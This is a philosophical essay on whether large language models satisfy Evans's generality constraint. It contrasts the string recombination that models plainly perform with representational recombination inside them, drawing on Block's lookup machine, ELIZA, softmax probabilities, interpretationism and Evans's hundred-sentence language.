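# Recombining words and recombining representations: language models and the generality constraint

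## The generality constraint and how a language model works

The generality constraint is a principle in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to have a thought. Roughly, it requires that thinkers be able to recombine their concepts. For example, anyone who can think that the kettle is hot, and who also has the concept of being empty, must be able to think that the kettle is empty. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans set out the constraint in *The Varieties of Reference*. He died in August 1980 with the book incomplete, and John McDowell edited it for publication in 1982, according to the biographical notice *Gareth Evans (12 May 1946 – 10 August 1980)*.

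The generality constraint can now be applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can produce a well-formed sentence about a hot kettle or an empty kettle, and it can do the same for almost any other pairing of a thing with a property. A person who could do this would ordinarily count as having the concepts involved. Whether the model has them depends on exactly what Evans required and on what happens inside the model as it produces its sentences.

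### What Evans required

Evans wrote on page 104 of the book that anyone who "can be credited with the thought that a is F" must also be equipped to entertain the thought that a is G, whatever property G is, provided they have a conception of it. Here a stands for a thing, and F and G stand for properties. To entertain a thought is to have it in mind without necessarily believing it, as when someone wonders whether the kettle is empty but suspects it is full.

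Taken literally, the sentence covers only changes of property. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point to a footnote where Evans made clear that he meant changes of the thing as well. There he placed the thought that a is F at the intersection of two series. One runs a is F, b is F, c is F, and so on; the other runs a is F, a is G, a is H. A grid shows the arrangement:

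| | hot | empty | cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| the kettle | the kettle is hot | the kettle is empty | the kettle is cracked |
| the cup | the cup is hot | the cup is empty | the cup is cracked |
| the bath | the bath is hot | the bath is empty | the bath is cracked |

Someone who can think the thought in the top left corner, and who has the other concepts, can also think every other thought in the top row and left column. The same reasoning applies to the row and column of each of those thoughts, so they can think every thought in the grid.

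Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, traces Evans's argument for the generality constraint to a claim about truth. To entertain the thought that the kettle is hot is to know what it would be for that thought to be true, and Evans held that this knowledge "must be the result of two pieces of knowledge". One is knowledge of which object is in question, and the other is knowledge of what it is for an object to be hot. The second has nothing in particular to do with kettles.

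The philosopher Christopher Peacocke later developed this into something close to a proof, which Lievers also lays out. Suppose a person can think that a is F. Because they have the concept F, they know what it is for any object to be F. They also understand what it is to combine a concept of a thing with a concept of a property, since they do this in thinking that a is F. If they also have a concept of a second thing, b, they know what it is for an object to be b. They then have everything they need to know what it would be for b to be F, so they can think that b is F too.

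The argument depends mostly on the words "any object whatever". A philosopher who believes that someone could have a perfectly good concept of heat that applied only to cooking utensils will reject that step, and with it the proof. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, finds the step stronger than the conclusion needs, since a general ability to combine concepts would support the same conclusion even if no single concept had its generality built in. The difference may not matter in practice for human beings, but for an artificial system it suggests looking for generality in both the parts and the operation that joins them.

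Evans was willing to concede that actual thinking may only approximate to the constraint, and philosophers still disagree about how large a shortfall to allow. Nobody in the debate counts it as a violation when a concussion or a painful memory keeps someone from thinking a particular thought.

Grzankowski also separates generality from productivity, the capacity to form an unlimited number of thoughts from limited means. A thinker with ten concepts of things, ten concepts of properties and no way of building longer thoughts would have only a hundred thoughts, but could still fully meet Evans's requirement. The quantity of a language model's output is not evidence that it meets the requirement.

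### Abilities, with or without symbols

The parts that recombine may resemble words. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, argued that people think in a "language of thought". On his account, someone who thinks that the kettle is hot has a sentence in the head, with one part that refers to the kettle and another that refers to heat. Many cognitive scientists accept at least part of this view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as mental representations, physical particulars that carry content much as printed words do.

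Evans preferred to talk about abilities. He described a thought as "a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities". Someone who thinks that the kettle is hot exercises an ability to think of the kettle and an ability to think of things as hot, and exercises the first ability again in thinking that the kettle is empty. This doesn't require a symbol for the kettle. Clapp and Duhau go further and treat the dispute over abilities and symbols as separate from the constraint itself, which concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, given the other thoughts they can have, and not what in the thinker makes that so.

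Because of this neutrality, failing to find a word-like item for "kettle" in an artificial neural network would not show that the network fails the constraint. Evans's view does require that the same ability be at work in both thoughts, though. This is harder to check than whether two printed words have the same letters, because two exercises of the same ability may look quite different from outside.

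Lievers contrasts Evans with P. F. Strawson, who explained the structure of thoughts by the structure of the sentences that express them. Evans reversed this traditional order of explanation and held that a sentence divides into subject and predicate because the thought it expresses does. Clapp and Duhau note that he nonetheless first introduced the idea behind the generality constraint through the understanding of sentences, which may be why readers sometimes take the constraint to be about language. On his considered view, the constraint applies to thinkers, and well-ordered sentences matter only as expressions of what the thinker can do.

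### The sound localiser

Evans thought that some representations in a person's brain fall well short of the requirement, such as those the brain uses to work out where a sound comes from. A noise from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In the simplest geometry, the delay is the distance between the ears, multiplied by the sine of the angle between the source and straight ahead, divided by the speed of sound. With ears 20 centimetres apart and sound travelling at 343 metres a second, a noise directly to one side produces a delay of a little under 0.6 milliseconds. To work out the direction from the delay, the brain has to use some value for the distance between the ears and some value for the speed of sound.

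So a scientist who attributes this computation to the brain credits it with representing the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. In a footnote that Grzankowski quotes, Evans says that this doesn't commit the scientist to anything more. Nothing suggests that the localising system could also represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees. The system uses its representation of a speed in only one calculation and can't substitute anything else for it.

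Grzankowski gives an example from vision that is closer to ordinary experience. He looks at a row of coloured patches, many of them nearly alike, and can see at a glance that patch X is the same colour as its neighbour Y. Patch Z is further along, and he cannot get a good look at X and Z together, so he has to look back and forth and rely on memory. He visually represents all three patches and sameness of colour, but he does not visually represent X and Z as the same colour, although he can easily think that they are the same colour.

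Philosophers call states like these nonconceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains the label by asking whether the owner of a state must have the concepts needed to say what the state represents. Someone who has a belief must have them. The belief that the car is in the driveway is about a car and a driveway, and a description in terms of particle physics would get the belief wrong even if it described the same situation. But a baby who turns towards a noise need not have any concept of speed, even though a scientist uses the phrase "speed of sound" to describe what the localiser represents.

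The generality constraint connects this definition with recombination. If having the concept of speed means being able to think about the speed of anything one can think of, then a system that can represent speed only in connection with sound lacks that concept and represents speed in some other way. On this understanding, a nonconceptual state represents something, but its parts cannot be freely reused in other thoughts.

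Cognitive science offers many candidates for representations that don't meet Evans's constraint. David Marr's theory of early vision includes states that register "zero-crossings", a technical notion that most sighted people have never encountered. Linguists credit ordinary speakers with tacit rules of grammar whose statement uses terms the speakers could not define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such representations are insulated, meaning that they function without entering into inferences with the person's beliefs. The same could be true of much of what is inside a language model, so a model that failed Evans's constraint might still represent a great many things.

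### Systematicity

Cognitive scientists usually discuss recombination as "systematicity", which is central to the argument against neural networks as models of the mind in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Johnson's *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) gives the standard example, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A creature without systematicity might be like one that Grzankowski borrows from Martin Davies, which has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks.

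*Talking our way to systematicity* (Salje, 2018) defines systematicity for any medium. A medium is systematic if a suitably idealised user who understands certain complex expressions also understands every other expression that its rules allow one to build from the same parts. Languages are systematic in this sense, and so are some other media, such as timelines. The parts of a timeline can be rearranged to depict a different history, as long as each stands for something that happens in time. A system can therefore recombine its parts without thinking in anything like sentences, which gives some support to Evans's reluctance to insist on symbols.

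Salje regards systematicity as a close descendant of the generality constraint, and Clapp and Duhau treat the two as equivalent, though they note that writers rarely specify which version of either they mean. The two differ mostly in how Fodor and Evans used them. Fodor treated systematicity as a fact about human minds that a good theory has to explain, whereas Evans proposed generality as a condition on crediting anyone with a thought. An organism with patchy abilities would surprise Fodor, but Evans would doubt that those abilities amounted to thoughts.

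The argument also depends on what "understands" means. Salje distinguishes a weak sense, which requires only grasping the words and how their arrangement determines the meaning of the whole, from a strong sense, which requires being able to conceive what would make the sentence true. In the weak sense, a speaker who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch" and "without an hour". In the strong sense this is doubtful, and Zoltán Szabó, the linguist who came up with the example, doubted it. Salje grants that language is systematic in the weak sense and then considers three arguments that human thought must be systematic too, based on the claims that language expresses thought, that thought resembles language, and that nobody could learn a language without systematic thought. None of them works as easily as it first seems to. If it is this hard to infer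 systematic thought from systematic language in humans, the inference can't be taken for granted for a machine.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the thing that does the representing. An English sentence and its French translation are different vehicles with the same content. In a brain, the vehicle is presumably some pattern of neural activity, and the content is what that pattern represents, such as a noise coming from the left.

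The distinction between contents and vehicles matters here because the structure that explains recombination could belong to either. Evans placed it in contents, and concluded that perceptions have a different kind of content from thoughts. Fodor placed it in vehicles, the sentences of the language of thought, and a defender of his view can hold that their contents have no structure at all. Grzankowski places it in neither, arguing that the thinker's abilities explain generality without any extra claim about contents. He adds that if seeing and believing had different kinds of content, it would be hard to explain how a person can simply believe what she sees.

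Engineers can record every number that a neural network computes, so the possible vehicles of representation are easy to observe. It is harder to work out which of those numbers represent something, and what they represent.

### Inside a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, applies a simple function and sends the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over a huge number of examples, so that the network's output improves on some measure. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how this produces a system that generates text.

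A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | tokens so far). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. To write a passage, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

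Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The lists then pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at every position by adding a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. Attention lets the list at the last position include information from "keys". The resulting numbers at a given layer and position, for a given input, are called the model's activations.

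A language model's weights stay fixed after training, whatever the model is writing about. Its activations exist only while it processes a particular text. If Evans's vocabulary applies to such a system at all, the system's abilities would have to rest on its weights, and it would exercise those abilities through its activations.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good responses to prompts and on human rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pretraining that a model only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the system but does not describe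 what the system contains, just as the pressure to reproduce does not describe how an eye works. They think many questions about a model's capacities can be answered only by studying the trained model.

On their account, a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if it carries information about some feature, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural, and the model uses that information in producing its output. A pattern that correlated with plural subjects would not qualify if the choice between "is" and "are" depended on something else. They add that a representation must also be capable of being wrong, and that whether a model's states meet this condition depends on a theory of what those states are for.

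When a model processes the sentences "The kettle is hot" and "The kettle is empty", the token for "kettle" starts from the same embedding in both. This is reuse of a word, and it is built into the model's design. By the last position in each sentence, the activations have taken in the rest of the sentence, and the model's continuation depends on them. They might include a component for the kettle that is the same in both cases and that later layers use in the same way, alongside another component for heat or emptiness. Or they might be two unrelated patterns, each of which training has tuned to produce suitable words.

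String recombination is the production of new grammatical arrangements of familiar words, and language models plainly do it. Representational recombination is the reuse of the same internal states in new combinations that guide what the system does, with each state making the same contribution to content each time. Only the second resembles what Evans required of a thinker, and even a model that had it might lack something else that concepts involve. It is an open question whether the states that produce a model's sentences recombine in this way.

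## Why being able to output any sentence does not meet the constraint

A short argument seems to show that language models already meet the generality constraint:

1. A model that can output "The kettle is hot" can also output "The kettle is empty" and "The bath is hot", and the same goes for every other thing and property it has words for.
2. Whoever can say something can think it.
3. So the model can think that the kettle is empty and that the bath is hot, which is what Evans requires.

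Inferring what people can think from what they say works well. If a colleague remarks that the kettle is hot and later that the bath is empty, nobody doubts that she could think that the kettle is empty, even without evidence about her brain. But the reason a language model can output any sentence has nothing to do with kettles or baths, so this ability is very little evidence of what it can think.

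### Every string has some probability

The last step of a language model's computation produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. An exponential is greater than zero however negative the score, so every token gets a positive probability. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and that, after "The kettle is", the model gave "hot" a score of 2, "empty" a score of 1 and "aardvark" a score of −5. Their probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.07%. The aardvark comes from Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, who point out that a model reading "The cat sat on the" assigns some probability to "aardvark"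 as well as to "mat".

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Each of these probabilities is positive, so their product is positive, and the model can output any sentence.

A language model can output any sentence even before it is trained. Its weights start out random, so its scores carry no information about English and, to a first approximation, all tokens are equally likely at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and counting "The kettle is empty." as five of them (including the full stop), the probability that the untrained model produces the sentence on a given attempt is (1/50,000)⁵, or about 3.2 × 10⁻²⁴. A computer making a billion attempts a second would produce it about once every ten million years. It would produce each of the other 3.1 × 10²³ strings of that length just as often, including the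 same five tokens in a scrambled order.

The untrained model can output the sentence only in the sense that a stranger can open a combination lock by guessing. With three dials of ten digits, she has one chance in a thousand, but she doesn't know how to open the lock. Evans's constraint requires something closer to knowing the combination. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) puts the constraint in terms of "capacities to think", so that having one thought about a thing brings with it the capacity for a range of others. A positive probability of outputting a sentence isn't a capacity of that kind, since repeated rolls of a die with 50,000 faces, one for each token, have it too.

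In practice, chatbots rarely draw from the full range of tokens. One common setting keeps only the few dozen most likely tokens at each step. Another keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and discards the rest. At 95%, the three-token example would keep "hot" and "empty" and drop "aardvark". Some programs always take the most likely token, so a given prompt has only one possible continuation. Computers also round extremely small numbers down to zero. So many deployed systems cannot, strictly speaking, output every sentence in every context, although a user can usually get a particular sentence by asking for it.

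These cut-offs do make the claim about output more interesting, because once a program discards unlikely tokens, the sentences it can output depend on which tokens training has made likely. An untrained model has not learned any such probabilities.

### Sentences without a thinker

A very small program with a list of a thousand nouns, a list of a thousand adjectives and the rule that a sentence consists of "The", a noun, "is" and an adjective can print a million sentences. It can pair every noun with every adjective, which is more thorough than any human speaker. But it will print "The kettle is hot" straight after "The kettle is cold", and it would run exactly as before if someone replaced "kettle" throughout with a made-up word. Evans used an imaginary language of a hundred sentences to argue that speakers with the same sentences might understand them in quite different ways.

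The grammar program is easy to dismiss because it ignores whatever anyone says to it. A program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s did respond, in the manner of a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it looked for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked, so a sentence containing both "father" and "everybody" would trigger one of the replies about fathers. It also swapped pronouns, so someone who typed "You don't agree with me" might be asked why they thought it didn't agree with them. This is string recombination, and it fooled people for short stretches, including Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

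Block then described a machine whose replies would never reveal that it was a machine. A person could type a great many different strings of sentences in an hour, but the number is finite because English has a finite number of words. Some of these strings read as conversations in which every second sentence is a reasonable reply to the one before. Block calls these sensible strings, and he imagines a large, clever and well-funded team of programmers writing them all down. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine searches its list for strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine searches for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

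The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed in the hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block draws the general conclusion that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

The machine illustrates Evans's point even more clearly than Block's. A user could get it to print that the kettle is hot, that the kettle is empty and that the bath is hot. But these sentences are separate entries on the list, and a technician could erase one without changing the others. When the machine prints "kettle" on two occasions, it doesn't exercise an ability to think of kettles on either. Its output recombines strings as well as any speaker's, but it produces that output without recombining anything inside it.

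Block argues that his machine does not have to be buildable, because his opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. To estimate how many strings the machine would need, he starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, by his own account arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. An hour's conversation would need about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

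That reply is fair, but it means the machine proves less about real systems than it may seem to. A language model is not a list of replies. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in it. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, adds that a model is merely copying only when the prompt and the reply already appear together in the training text, and that there isn't enough text in the world for this to happen generally. Even a model that reproduced an old passage would have to find a suitable one, which he regards as an extremely hard inference problem in itself.

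A model with a trillion weights has one weight for every thousand twenty-word sentences, going by Block's guess at how many there are, and it can respond to whole conversations. It must therefore produce most of its replies by reusing the same weights in different ways, which Block's machine does not do.

Limited storage shows that a system reuses some parts, but not which parts it reuses or whether they mean the same thing each time. The reused parts need not include one for kettles and one for heat. The grammar program saves space by generating a million sentences from two thousand words and one rule, and Weizenbaum's program did so by reusing templates. A language model might save space by learning stock phrases, topics and patterns of argument that cut across the boundaries between concepts.

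Block considers a related way of excluding his machine. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. A defender of behavioural tests could say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by some method that avoids this explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the definition now includes a condition on what goes on inside the machine. Someone who argues that a language model's sentences are good evidence of thought because the model is too small to have stored them is likewise relying on a claim about what goes on inside the model.

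### Saying and thinking

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a person who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically. They use the case to separate whether someone's words are meaningful from whether the speaker has beliefs and desires, but it is also a counterexample to the claim that whoever can say something can think it. Being able to pronounce a French sentence about a kettle does not enable the speaker to think about kettles, and she gains no new thoughts by learning to pronounce more sentences. Block describes a similar case of a person who memorises replies in Chinese while understanding only English.

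A defender of the argument might answer that these speakers aren't really saying anything, since saying that the kettle is empty means expressing the thought that it is, and the person reading aloud doesn't do that. This is a reasonable use of "say", but it makes the claim that a model can say any sentence harder to establish, because the softmax function guarantees only that the model can produce the words, not that it expresses a thought by producing them. The argument seems plausible because it moves between using "say" to mean producing the words and using it to mean expressing the thought. Someone can produce the words without being able to think the thought, and to claim that a model can express the thought is to assume what the argument was meant to prove.

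Evans's constraint is also conditional. If a subject has some thoughts, it must be able to have certain others. A kettle satisfies this trivially because it has no thoughts, so satisfying the constraint can't show that something thinks. The constraint is better suited to ruling things out, as when Evans ruled out crediting the sound localiser with a concept of speed. Someone arguing that language models think would need an independent reason to credit a model with the thought that the kettle is hot before it mattered whether the model could also think that the kettle is empty.

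Critics have used Evans's constraint to deny that language models think, as in an essay in the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily. The constraint suits this use because it states a necessary condition for thought, but the denial needs evidence too. Pointing out that a model's sentences are a poor guide to its thoughts removes one reason for believing that it has any. The model could still have states that recombine, even if its fluency doesn't depend on them. Using the constraint to show that a model doesn't think requires showing that its states fail to recombine, which is about as hard as showing that they do.

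### What training adds

The better argument from output relies on which sentences a model makes more probable. Noam Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and the same words in reverse order, to argue that grammar is different from statistical frequency. Since both strings were unlikely to have occurred in English, he thought that a statistical model could treat them as equally remote from the language. An untrained network fits his description quite well, because it assigns roughly the same tiny probability to the words in either order, but trained models do not. Millière and Buckner describe many experiments that compare the probabilities a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical continuations, and find that models' predictions are sensitive to grammatical structure, including relations between distant words.

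Grammatical output is not enough to meet the constraint, however. Rothschild imagines a system that writes fluent, idiomatic English but is a kind of idiot. Asked why different US states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. Language models generally do much better. In August 2024, Rothschild asked one what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side, at a speed depending on the slope and the friction, and might fall off the edge if nothing stopped it. This was the first example he tried, and he offers it only as an illustration, but chatbot users will have seen similar answers.

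Descartes thought no machine could have this sort of ability. In the *Discourse on the Method* he allowed that a machine might utter words, and even suitable ones when someone touched it in a certain place. He denied that it could arrange words in different ways to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, which language models now do routinely.

An argument that a language model meets the constraint should start from something like the way it uses sentences in context, rather than from the mere chance that it prints them. A trained model is more likely to print "The kettle is empty" after a sentence about someone pouring out the last of the water, and is then likely to go on to say that the kettle needs filling. It does the same with the bath, the cup and the petrol tank. The untrained network and the grammar program can't do any of this, and Weizenbaum's program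 could not have kept it up for long.

This is a serious reason to believe in representational recombination. If a model had one internal component for emptiness, which it used for both kettles and baths, we would expect it to make apt remarks about both, and about things whose emptiness people seldom mention. The simplest alternative explanation, Block's list of replies, can't be how a real model works.

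A model could also write sensibly about empty kettles and empty baths without drawing on any general knowledge of what it is for a thing to be empty. The training text includes many remarks about each, and the model could have learnt to continue each kind from its own examples, with little in common between the two routines except the word "empty". Researchers try to rule this out by keeping particular combinations out of the training data and testing the model on them. Millière and Buckner's general view is that a system's performance on a task is only defeasible evidence of an underlying competence, meaning evidence that further findings can overturn.

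A model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, whereas Evans required only that a thinker be able to entertain the thought that a is G. People can entertain thoughts that hardly anyone would put into words. A well-trained model should give "The bath is jealous" a low probability, but that is little evidence about whether the model could make sense of the idea if a fairy tale called for it. The preference for sensible combinations supports the case for language models because it shows sensitivity to more than word order, but a model may still be able to handle the combinations it disfavours.

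### Other people's speech

Defenders of language models can fairly complain about a double standard. Hardly anyone has looked inside another person's head, and people credit each other with thoughts mostly because of what they say. Defenders can ask why speech is enough evidence for a person but not for a model.

The philosopher of language Michael Dummett took a similar view. In a passage that Block quotes, he considers a Martian that learns a human language and a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker. He thinks one could ascribe knowledge of the language to either "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if their internal mechanisms were completely different from ours. Block agrees with much of this. He imagines that humans and Martians trade, watch each other's films and write for each other's journals, and then discover that their psychological mechanisms differ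 in many ways. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were not intelligent after all. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, do not produce intelligent behaviour, which leaves room for many kinds that do.

So Block's argument doesn't support the idea that a language model must work like a brain, but it does affect how much speech counts as evidence of intelligence. Block accepts that people normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs, but he thinks it is part of the ordinary concept that these can mislead. His example is a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. People who learn of this method stop admiring Jones's chess, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

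We have background reasons to believe that other people have thoughts. Their brains are like ours, they learnt to speak in much the same way, and when they say that the kettle is empty, they often go and fill it. This does not prove that they have thoughts, but it makes the alternatives, such as a list of stored replies in their heads, too far-fetched to take seriously. A language model shares much less of this background. It learnt from the sentences of people who have concepts, so we would expect its sentences to resemble theirs considerably whether or not it had concepts itself.

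Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that this underrates ordinary judgement. On their view, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, people can reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they can do so with language models in the same way as with humans. Users consistently say, and mean literally, that the model answered. Answering makes sense only as the act of a being with beliefs and intentions, so anyone with good reason to say that the model answered also has good reason to credit it with beliefs and intentions.

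A lot depends on whether the practice stays reliable outside the population in which it developed, and Weizenbaum's secretary gives some reason for doubt. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better models become at imitating human language, the more easily people see them as more human than they are, and that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. His warning applies to the judgements that Cappelen and Dever want to rely on. Those judgements could still be right, but an observer who would say that the model answered whether or not it did has not found out whether it did.

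### When behaviour is all there is

A more radical reply is that there is nothing to find out beyond how the system behaves. According to interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained in terms of beliefs and desires. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to succeed. No particular internal state is necessary. An interpretationist can accept the generality constraint as a condition on patterns of behaviour. We could then credit a system with the thought that the kettle is empty only if we were also prepared to explain its behaviour by crediting it with a range of related thoughts about kettles and empty things.

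This closes the gap between behaviour and thought, but it doesn't make the argument from strings work. Having a positive probability of printing a sentence doesn't reveal goals or make beliefs a good explanation. Interpretationists need evidence that a system pursues aims in a fairly stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence mixed. Their evidence in favour includes coding agents, which use a language model to carry out a software task over many steps. Such an agent divides the job into parts, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that the agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the test to pass.

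On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions and that each session typically starts from nothing. Small changes in wording can produce quite different behaviour, and they regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the case. One might reply that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. They think both replies deserve further work and leave the question open.

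Block's machine is also a problem for interpretationists. It responds as sensibly as a person for an hour, so on their view it seems that it must have beliefs for that hour. They could accept this, or they could say that the machine's list of stored strings explains its replies better than beliefs do. The second answer is more attractive, but it makes the machine's internal workings relevant again. If discovering a list can defeat an explanation in terms of beliefs, other discoveries about a system's internal workings might too.

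Some philosophers think the interpretationist standard is too low. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it leads us to credit artificial systems with more mental states than they have. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more conciliatory. He describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that keep what is useful about the interpretation without settling whether the beliefs are real. Based on a model's behaviour, one could say that it has the quasi-thought that the kettle is empty and the quasi-thought that the bath is hot. That seems sensible, but it doesn't answer Evans's question of whether a thinker draws on the same ability in both cases, because the terms are meant to be neutral about what lies behind the behaviour.

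### Thinking in writing

We have so far treated the model's sentences as end products, but in many models they are also part of the processing. Developers now train models to write out reasoning before they answer, and the model reads each token it has written when it computes the next one. If it writes "The kettle is empty, so it will overheat if someone switches it on", those words become input to everything that follows.

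A written sentence is a vehicle of representation, and its parts recombine easily. The same token "kettle" can appear in any number of sentences, and the rules of English determine how it combines with other words. If a model does its thinking in text, then its recombination of strings might just be its recombination of representations, and there would be no need to look for a second kind behind it. Such a model seems to reason in an outer language, whereas Fodor thought that people reason in an inner one.

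Rothschild defends a view that fits this, arguing that natural language is a medium of thought for AI systems and makes general reasoning feasible because it leaves out so much. A message that someone's bicycle has been stolen takes around two hundred bits to store, whereas a fifteen-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about twelve million. Either would inform the owner, but the message has far fewer possible continuations, so it is much easier to predict what comes next. Rothschild wrote the paper in 2024, before models that reason at length in text were widespread, and added in 2026 that their arrival supports his conclusions. He also takes language models as proof that a system can learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought, which Fodor had thought impossible.

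A separate question is whether a model reaches its answer through the reasoning it writes. According to Millière and Buckner, writing out steps lets a model solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass through its layers, particularly those where each step depends on the result of the one before. But they also cite experiments in which the logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. A person working through a proof on paper uses what she writes on one line to work out the next. A model may use its text in the same way, or the text may help for some other reason, such as by giving the network more computation before it produces an answer.

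Even when the text does carry the reasoning, a word such as "empty" contributes to a train of thought only through the way it is read. If Weizenbaum had connected his program to itself, so that each reply became its next input, it would have kept recombining words without understanding any more than before. A reasoning model differs in how its layers process the words it has written, and the activations they compute give each word its contribution to content. If the layers treat "empty" in the same way after "The kettle is" and after "The bath is", and go on to use it to reach the right conclusions in both cases, then the model's writing is a medium in which concepts could recombine. If they process the two sentences by unrelated routes, the two uses of "empty" share only their spelling. The written text does make the reasoning easier to inspect, and researchers can change a word in it to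 see whether the answer changes.

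## How two systems can share every sentence and differ inside

A model that writes sensibly about empty kettles and empty baths might use one ability for both, or two unrelated abilities that happen to produce the word "empty". Evans (1981) worked out how to tell such cases apart in human speakers in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*. He was replying to the philosopher Crispin Wright, who doubted that anything could justify crediting speakers with one theory of their language rather than another when both give every sentence the same meaning.

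### The hundred-sentence language

Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so the language has a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy.

One theory of what the sentences mean, which Evans called T1, has a separate axiom for each of the hundred sentences, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". His alternative, T2, has twenty-one axioms. Ten pair names with people, as in "a denotes John", and ten give the conditions for predicates, as in "an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald". The last axiom, for combining names with predicates, is that a sentence is true if and only if the object its name denotes satisfies its predicate. Together with the axioms for a and F, it entails that Fa is true if and only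 if John is bald. Every axiom of T1 follows from T2 in this way, so the two theories give every sentence the same truth condition.

Suppose Sam understands the language sentence by sentence, as T1 describes, and Wanda understands it word by word, as T2 describes. They agree on the meaning of all hundred sentences. In Evans's terms, Sam tacitly knows T1 and Wanda tacitly knows T2, which means that each theory matches how that speaker's understanding works, even if the speaker couldn't state the theory.

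Evans explained this using dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways. Sam has a hundred of them, one for each sentence. Wanda has twenty, which operate only in combination. She tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if, whenever she hears *a* joined to a predicate she understands, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if John has the property the predicate stands for. Her knowledge of *F* is a similar tendency to judge correctly whenever she hears *F* joined to a name she understands.

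If a disposition were only a regularity in behaviour, Sam would have Wanda's dispositions, since he also judges correctly every sentence that contains a. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, to mean an internal state that causes the responses. Wanda has one state that helps cause her responses to all ten sentences containing a, and each of her responses depends on two such states. Sam's responses to those ten sentences have ten separate causes.

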